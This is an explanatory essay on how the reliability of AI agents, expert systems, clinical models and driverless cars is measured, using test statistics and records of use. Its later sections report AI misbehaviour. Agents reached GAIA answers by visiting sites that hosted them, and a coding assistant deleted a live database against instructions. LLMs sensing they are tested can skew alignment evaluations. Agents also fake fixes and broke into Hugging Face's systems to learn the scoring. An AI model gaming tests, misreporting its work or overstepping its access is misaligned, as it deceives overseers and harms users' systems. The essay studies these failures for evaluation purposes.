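(2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, the possible scores are:

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
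| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An earlier version of the study used a formula that gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all end the same way. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, according to the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test, often by going directly to a website that hosted them. It blocked these routes for the final version.

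Rabanser and colleagues note several limits of their study. Its two benchmarks cover few of the tasks people give to agents. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and another might give different results. They used an LLM to judge safety, and its judgments may be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. The low temperature they used may also make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

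### How far reliability lags

The outcome-consistency formula has another limitation, which affects the study's main conclusion. An agent that fails every time scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores only 0.04, although any user would prefer the second. As models improve from very poor to mediocre, their consistency scores should therefore fall, and they should rise again only as the models approach perfect accuracy.

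The scores on Princeton's website follow this pattern. The least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7 percent of the time, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The ten agents with accuracies between 27 and 72 percent score between 0.55 and 0.73. The four most accurate agents, at 74 to 80 percent, score between 0.81 and 0.87. The best agents are clearly more consistent than the ten in the middle, although a trend line through all 15 would look fairly flat.

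The scale of the overall reliability score also makes its lag behind accuracy look larger. Between the least and the most accurate agent, accuracy rises from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85. Because reliability starts at 0.69, it can rise by at most 0.31. The increase is about 76 percent of the maximum possible for accuracy and about 52 percent for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw numbers suggest.

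Comparing agents of similar accuracy avoids both problems. Two agents on the website succeed 49.9 and 50.3 percent of the time, but their outcome consistency is 0.67 and 0.55, respectively. This supports the study's more basic point that agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they succeed. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two agents with five runs per task.

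### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Developers have reason to improve consistency as well as capability. An agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is much easier to debug than one that fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100 percent accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but they call the argument for improving capability alone "practically vacuous" for now. Current models fall well short of that accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

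The objection partly holds even when accuracy is below 100 percent. An agent with average accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², because the average of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. This minimum is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. Measuring outcome consistency separately therefore adds little on tasks that an agent almost never fails.

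Even perfect accuracy on τ-bench would not show that an agent is safe, because an agent can break the airline's rules and still complete the task. The benchmark compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one, so an agent that changes the right booking without first verifying the caller's identity would pass. Skipping that check could let a stranger into a customer's account.

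Results from newer models have so far supported the reply more than the objection. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton reports only small reliability gains on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These may be more consistent, but neither met the employee standard when Hong tested them on Epoch AI's regular work, so models have not yet reached near-perfect accuracy on that kind of task.

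### Task length at 50 and 80 percent success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success depends on the length of a task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first do each task, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that can be written as

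probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value of *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80 percent. Both describe the difficulty of tasks, and an agent usually finishes a task it can do several times faster than a person.

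The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. These two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

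An 80 percent horizon is still an average over tasks. Unlike repeated runs, it doesn't show whether an agent gets consistent results on the same task. GPT-5 had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and its failures included both tasks it never completed and tasks it completed only some of the time. Over six runs per task, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its pass^6 was about one third and its pass@6 about two thirds.

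Horizons have since grown much longer. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 percent. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50 percent figure as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the agent could do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had measured how long people took on five of them.

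METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Progress is clearest where a program can check the result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's update, staff found no useful evaluations among those that AI models designed for them.

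*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

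METR finds very similar trends in the length of tasks models can complete at 50 and 80 percent success, and expects the same at higher success rates. More capable models are also more dependable on tasks of a given length. GPT-4 succeeded on about half of four-minute tasks, and GPT-5 succeeded on more than 80 percent. But as models improve, people give them longer tasks, on which they fail more often.

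The two horizons may have diverged recently, however. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew more than fivefold, while the 80 percent horizon grew by a factor of about two and a half. METR changed its tasks and calculations in between, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, so this is weak evidence of a lasting change. If the gap kept widening, a hospital that needed 80 percent success would benefit from new models much more slowly than the headline 50 percent figures suggest.

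### Repeated mistakes

A few runs of a task can reveal that an agent is erratic, but they can't show that the task is safe to delegate. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45 percent, because an agent that fails that often would still succeed five times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵). By the 3/*n* rule for perfect scores, evaluators would need about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 percent. Averages over many tasks are more precise, so five runs per task were enough for the Princeton study to compare models.

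Running a task several times can also improve accuracy if the system takes a majority vote. When an adviser is right 80 percent of the time on a case and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90 percent of the time. When it is right only 30 percent of the time, a majority vote lowers this to 22 percent. Voting makes the adviser more consistent on both cases but more accurate only on the first. Using several agents built on the same model may not help either. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that such agents often fail together, so it would be wrong to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

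Like semantic entropy, repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Suppose the antibiotic adviser recommends clindamycin in all 300 runs for a patient with *Bacteroides* meningitis. MYCIN's RULE145 would have removed the drug, and a specialist could spot the error in the first answer. The other 299 runs would only confirm that the adviser will give the same advice for the next such patient.

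## Records of systems in use

Records of a system in use provide the most direct evidence of reliability in the engineering sense, performance as required under stated conditions, but only if someone counts both the failures and the occasions when the system could have failed. Use can reveal a mistake that the system repeats in every test run. When a system recommends antibiotics in a hospital, for example, its mistakes can be detected because the laboratory reports within days which drugs work against each patient's bacterium. Use also exposes the system to cases that no tester thought of.

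### XCON on the factory floor

The computer maker DEC was well placed to count both the uses and the errors of XCON, its expert system for configuring computers. Customers' orders went through the program, and a missing part would delay the machine.

Testing beforehand had been modest. Kube-Dojo's account, *The Rule-Based Fortune*, draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and John McDermott, who created the program under the name R1. In late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found mistakes, the developers changed the rules, and the program configured the same orders again. Even a perfect score on 50 new orders would have been compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 percent, by the 3/*n* rule.

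DEC began using the program in January 1980, and it continued to make mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues report that DEC almost cancelled it three times, because the name "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert. A group at the company sorted the problem reports into five kinds: a wrong description of a part, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an error in the order itself, and confusion by the person who sent the report. For each of the first four, a particular person had to find the right information and fix the system.

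XCON had about 750 rules in 1980 and about 3,300 by November 1983. Bobrow's group classified about 2,500 of the added rules. About half refined what the program already knew, 35 percent covered new types of computer, and 15 percent gave XCON new tasks, such as laying out cables. Even a flawless program would therefore have needed about half of these rules, because DEC kept changing its products and giving XCON more to do.

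*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers had needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves.

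XCON's accuracy is hard to establish. Bobrow and colleagues say that it configured over 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 computers, but this seems to be the share of orders it handled, not the share it got right. A set of university lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives 95 to 98 percent accuracy and 80,000 orders by 1986, but cites no source for these figures. If they are right, XCON made mistakes on between 1,600 and 4,000 orders. That error rate would be unacceptable in a hospital program that sets doses, but DEC could tolerate it because a wrong configuration usually meant a delay while someone fetched a part, and because XCON was more accurate than the process it replaced.

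A system can also have a good record even though its rules are faulty. The rule checker COVER found conflicts and gaps in five expert systems that their developers had already delivered. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* notes that these systems still worked, apparently because everyday cases never reached the faulty logic. Their users had good evidence only about everyday cases, so they could not tell from it how a system would handle an unusual case that set off a fault.

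### Why clinics never used MYCIN

MYCIN has no record of reliability in use because no doctor ever used it routinely on patients. Outside specialists had rated the treatments it recommended at least as highly as those chosen by Stanford's faculty.

Its builders give their reasons in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The team also doubted that doctors would go to this trouble, since most seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, even though studies of prescribing showed that they needed help.

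Development of MYCIN stopped in late 1978, partly because two of the team's infectious-disease specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the builders had become more interested in fixing MYCIN's weaknesses in a new program. Over the next five years, new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins changed how doctors treated several common infections. MYCIN's rules did not cover these drugs, so the program no longer suited the job, even though its high score was still an accurate measure of its performance.

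The team designed ONCOCIN, its cancer-treatment adviser, to fit the clinic's routine. Doctors already filled in a paper form at each visit, so ONCOCIN put the form on a screen and worked out its advice while they typed. Doctors spent five to seven minutes at the terminal per visit and could learn the system in half an hour. The Stanford clinic began limited use in May 1981.

*The Problem of Evaluation*, by MYCIN's builders, lists nine stages of development, and a formal test of the system's advice is only the fourth. The fifth is a test of whether the intended users accept the system, and at the time essentially no expert system had been formally assessed on that. The sixth is a long field test with many cases and with users the developers don't control. MYCIN's scores came from complete case summaries, so they can't show what it would have advised if a doctor had skipped half of its questions.

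### The Epic sepsis model

Statistical models reached far more patients than MYCIN, sometimes before anyone outside the developer had checked them. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, built a model into that software to warn staff which patients were at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. The first version was a regression model with fixed weights, similar to the Korean antibiotic model.

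In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients whose data the developer had not used. They compared the model's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
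| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 cases, or 33 percent, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A third measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's group found 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes the model's discrimination and calibration as poor.

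Much of the gap depends on which scores are counted. Wong's group used only those from before the onset of sepsis. When they also included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's own figures. But by then doctors may already have noticed the illness and ordered tests or drugs, in which case a warning is of little use to them.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether patients or alerts are counted. If 12 percent of flagged patients have sepsis, a nurse has to check about eight patients to find one case. *Transforming sepsis management* gives about 109 alerts per true case for the same model. The model keeps recalculating each patient's score, so one patient can set off many alerts, and few of them come shortly before sepsis begins. The per-patient figure helps judge whether the model picks out the right patients, and the per-alert figure helps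 estimate how often it will interrupt the staff.

Both figures would also change from one hospital to another. The model flagged 33 percent of patients with sepsis and 17 percent of those without. The share of flagged patients who have sepsis is

0.33*s* / (0.33*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*))

where *s* is the share of all patients who develop it. At Michigan *s* was about 7 percent. In an intensive-care unit where it was 20 percent, the same model would be right about a third of the time when it raised an alert. On a ward where it was 1 percent, it would be right about one time in 50. Real differences between hospitals are larger still, because the model's ability to rank patients varies as well. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

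Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is a different kind of model, made of many decision trees. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it uses a newer definition of sepsis. Wong's results are therefore weak evidence about its performance. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, but the results still varied widely between institutions, and most of the model's many alerts were still false. The study recommends that every hospital test the model locally.

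Local testing gets harder once staff act on the alerts. If a nurse sees an alert, calls a doctor, and the patient gets antibiotics in time to prevent sepsis, the record shows an alert with no sepsis, which counts as a false alarm. A very useful model could therefore look inaccurate. To distinguish prevented cases from false alarms, a hospital could compare wards that see the alerts with similar wards where the model runs silently.

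### The arithmetic of a clean record

People often cite years without an accident as proof of safety. How much such a record proves depends on how rare the accident is supposed to be. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is

e^(−λ*t*)

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for time *t* without failing is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5 percent when λ*t* is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/*t* would have had less than a 5 percent chance of running that long without failing, so 3/*t* is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. The 3/*n* rule for test questions comes from the same calculation.

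Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 machines. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached this conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered the usual way around the problem, running several independently written programs and taking a vote. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs,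 and showing that failures are independent at such low rates would take as much testing as before.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing should give it about an even chance of running for another *t* hours. Ten years without a failure is therefore good evidence that the system will run for another week, but poor evidence that it will run for another thousand years. They also examined other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, and found none strong enough to support claims about periods so much longer than the system had already run.

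Testing can still work for more modest targets. A hospital that would accept one serious error in 1,000 prescriptions needs about 3,000 prescriptions without a serious error, which a large hospital could collect within a year. But it must also be able to recognise serious errors.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars fall between these cases, because deaths on the road are rare but not as rare as air disasters. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out the numbers in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

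3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, and at the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive their way to proof before putting the cars on sale.

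Fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same mileage gives a far more precise estimate of the injury rate. Waymo reported about 80 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

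The record also depends on what counts as a failure. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. A count of fatal crashes involving a Waymo would include this one, but a count of crashes that a Waymo caused would not.

### Incidents without a count of uses

For LLMs, the public record is mostly incidents. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. Pan and colleagues recount that the report contained apparent AI-generated errors, including nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court. The same year, the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser's group cites the case as an example of the gap between good test results and failures in use.

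Both incidents show that such failures happen and suggest remedies. A publisher can check every reference, and a company can deny a coding assistant access to its live data. But neither incident gives a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many reports consultants wrote with AI that year and how many databases coding assistants worked on safely. It would also require knowing what share of failures became public, since a firm that finds an invented reference before publication has no reason to announce it.

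Trends in incidents are just as hard to interpret. One public tracker's count of US court cases with AI-fabricated citations rose about eightfold in the year to June 2026. An eightfold rise in lawyers' use of AI could explain this without any decline in the models' reliability. If use only doubled, either fabricated citations reached courts more often per use or judges noticed a larger share of them.

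California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars drove and every disengagement, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed the reports from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
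| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove by far the most miles. A ranking by number of disengagements alone would have put it last.

The last column also needs care, because Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, perhaps because the cars changed routes or the fleet changed. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish Waymo's improvement from chance, though they still could for Cruise and Pony AI. The same clustering weakens the 3/*n* rule, since a thousand uneventful trips along one quiet road provide much less evidence of reliability than a thousand on different roads.

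Disengagement counts also depend on the test driver. A cautious driver may take over when a crash was unlikely, and the counts miss dangerous moments when nobody took over. Similarly, if doctors catch most of an AI adviser's mistakes, a low count of harmed patients in medical records reflects the doctors' checking as well as the adviser's reliability. If the doctors came to trust the adviser and stopped checking its advice, the count could rise even though the adviser had not changed.

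Pan's group finds that no public repository yet records both AI agents' failures and how much people used the agents. They recommend logging every failure with the task, the model version, the tools used and the amount of use, in hours or tool calls. Companies that run agents already have most of this information, so the main obstacle is getting them to share it.

### When an update restarts the count

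XCON's maintainers changed about half its rules every year, but they could list the changed rules and rerun old orders that used them. Retraining an LLM may change billions of weights at once, and nobody can list the patients who will get different advice as a result. Pan and colleagues warn that a new prompt, a new tool or a change in the documents the model searches can also invalidate earlier evidence.

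If a record of use counts only for the version that produced it, frequent updates limit how low a rate of harm the record can show. Suppose a hospital treats 500 suitable infections a month and the developer replaces the model every three months. Each version is then used for 1,500 patients. Even if none of them comes to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/1,500, or one in 500. The count restarts with each new version, so the hospital could not show a lower rate even after using the adviser for 20 years.

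An old version's record is useful if the new version resembles it. Waymo's 127 million miles cover many versions of its software, and combining them makes sense if updates seldom make the driving worse. The hospital could check whether an update makes its adviser worse by running the old and new versions on the same recent cases. It could also refuse updates for a year, if the developer allows that, but the adviser's knowledge would then become outdated, as MYCIN's did.

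Monitoring can detect a change in a system's failure rate if there are enough cases. If the adviser normally picks an ineffective drug for 2 percent of patients, a hospital with 500 patients a month expects about 10 failures, and a month with 20 would be a clear warning. A hospital with 50 patients a month expects one failure, and would see two or more by chance in about a quarter of all months. An alarm set at two would therefore go off by chance about once every four months, and one set much higher could take many months to detect a doubling of the failure rate. Small hospitals could detect changes sooner by pooling their records, as long as they use the same version of the adviser.

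### Models that suspect a test

Records of use build up slowly and updates make them less relevant, so people must still rely on tests before release. Using test results to predict reliability in use assumes that the system behaves the same way in both settings. XCON and the sepsis model could not tell a test case from a real one, but recent LLMs often generate text about the possibility that they are being tested.

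This matters most in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise.

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 such tests without misbehaving. Normally the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour would be 0.3 percent. But if the model considered in 900 of the tests that it might be in a test, only the other 100 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the bound for those is 3/100, or 3 percent. The 1,000 tests are then weaker evidence about ordinary use by a factor of 10, unless there is another reason to believe that the suspicion makes no difference.

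A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not change its behaviour, and counting the runs in which it mentions a test does not show whether it does. The model might also suspect a test just as often when it works for real customers, in which case the tests would represent real use quite well. Evaluators can investigate both possibilities by comparing behaviour in runs with and without the suspicion and by measuring how often it arises in real work. The suspicion is also less of a problem for tests of knowledge. A model that suspects a test and still names the right antibiotic for 900 out of 1,000 patients evidently has the knowledge to do so, although it might take less care when it does not suspect a test.

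Software in millions of Volkswagen diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. The laboratory results were accurate but almost useless for predicting emissions on the road. The discrepancy came to light after researchers measured exhaust during normal driving. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, whereas an LLM's tendency to treat a prompt as a possible test emerges from training, but in both cases measurements from ordinary use can show how the system behaves outside the test.

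### Agents that cheat

Even an agent that doesn't suspect it is being tested can spoil a test by getting the score without doing the task. For example, agents could look up GAIA's answers on a website until the Princeton researchers blocked them from doing so.

If a benchmark counts cheated runs as successes, the share of runs that succeed without cheating could be as low as the score minus the cheating rate. The table applies this calculation to three hypothetical agents that each score 80 percent.

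| Imaginary agent | Cheating rate | Lowest possible share of honest successes |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cheat | 1% | 79% |
| Occasional cheat | 10% | 70% |
| Habitual cheat | 60% | 20% |

Correcting for cheating changes the score of an agent that rarely cheats by less than the margin of error on most benchmarks, but if an agent cheats habitually, readers could learn very little about its abilities from the score alone. Cheating can therefore reverse a ranking, as contamination can. Unlike contamination, it can't be fixed by writing new questions, because the agent exploits how the test works rather than its memory of the answers.

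A cheating rate applies only to the tasks used to measure it, since every agent's rate would be zero on a task that offers no opportunity to cheat. Evaluators therefore have to correct a benchmark score for cheating by looking for it in runs of that benchmark.

Some agents have acted outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Pan and colleagues count such escapes as reliability failures in their own right, because an evaluation like this can do harm outside the laboratory.

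Cheating also affects records of use. If an agent claims to have fixed a program but has only made the error message disappear, a log that relies on the agent's own report or a simple automatic check will count the job as a success. A company that wants a true failure rate needs people to check a random sample of finished jobs, including those logged as successes. If they check 300 logged successes and find none that are false, the rate of false successes in the log is probably below 1 percent. That estimate holds only until the system is next updated.
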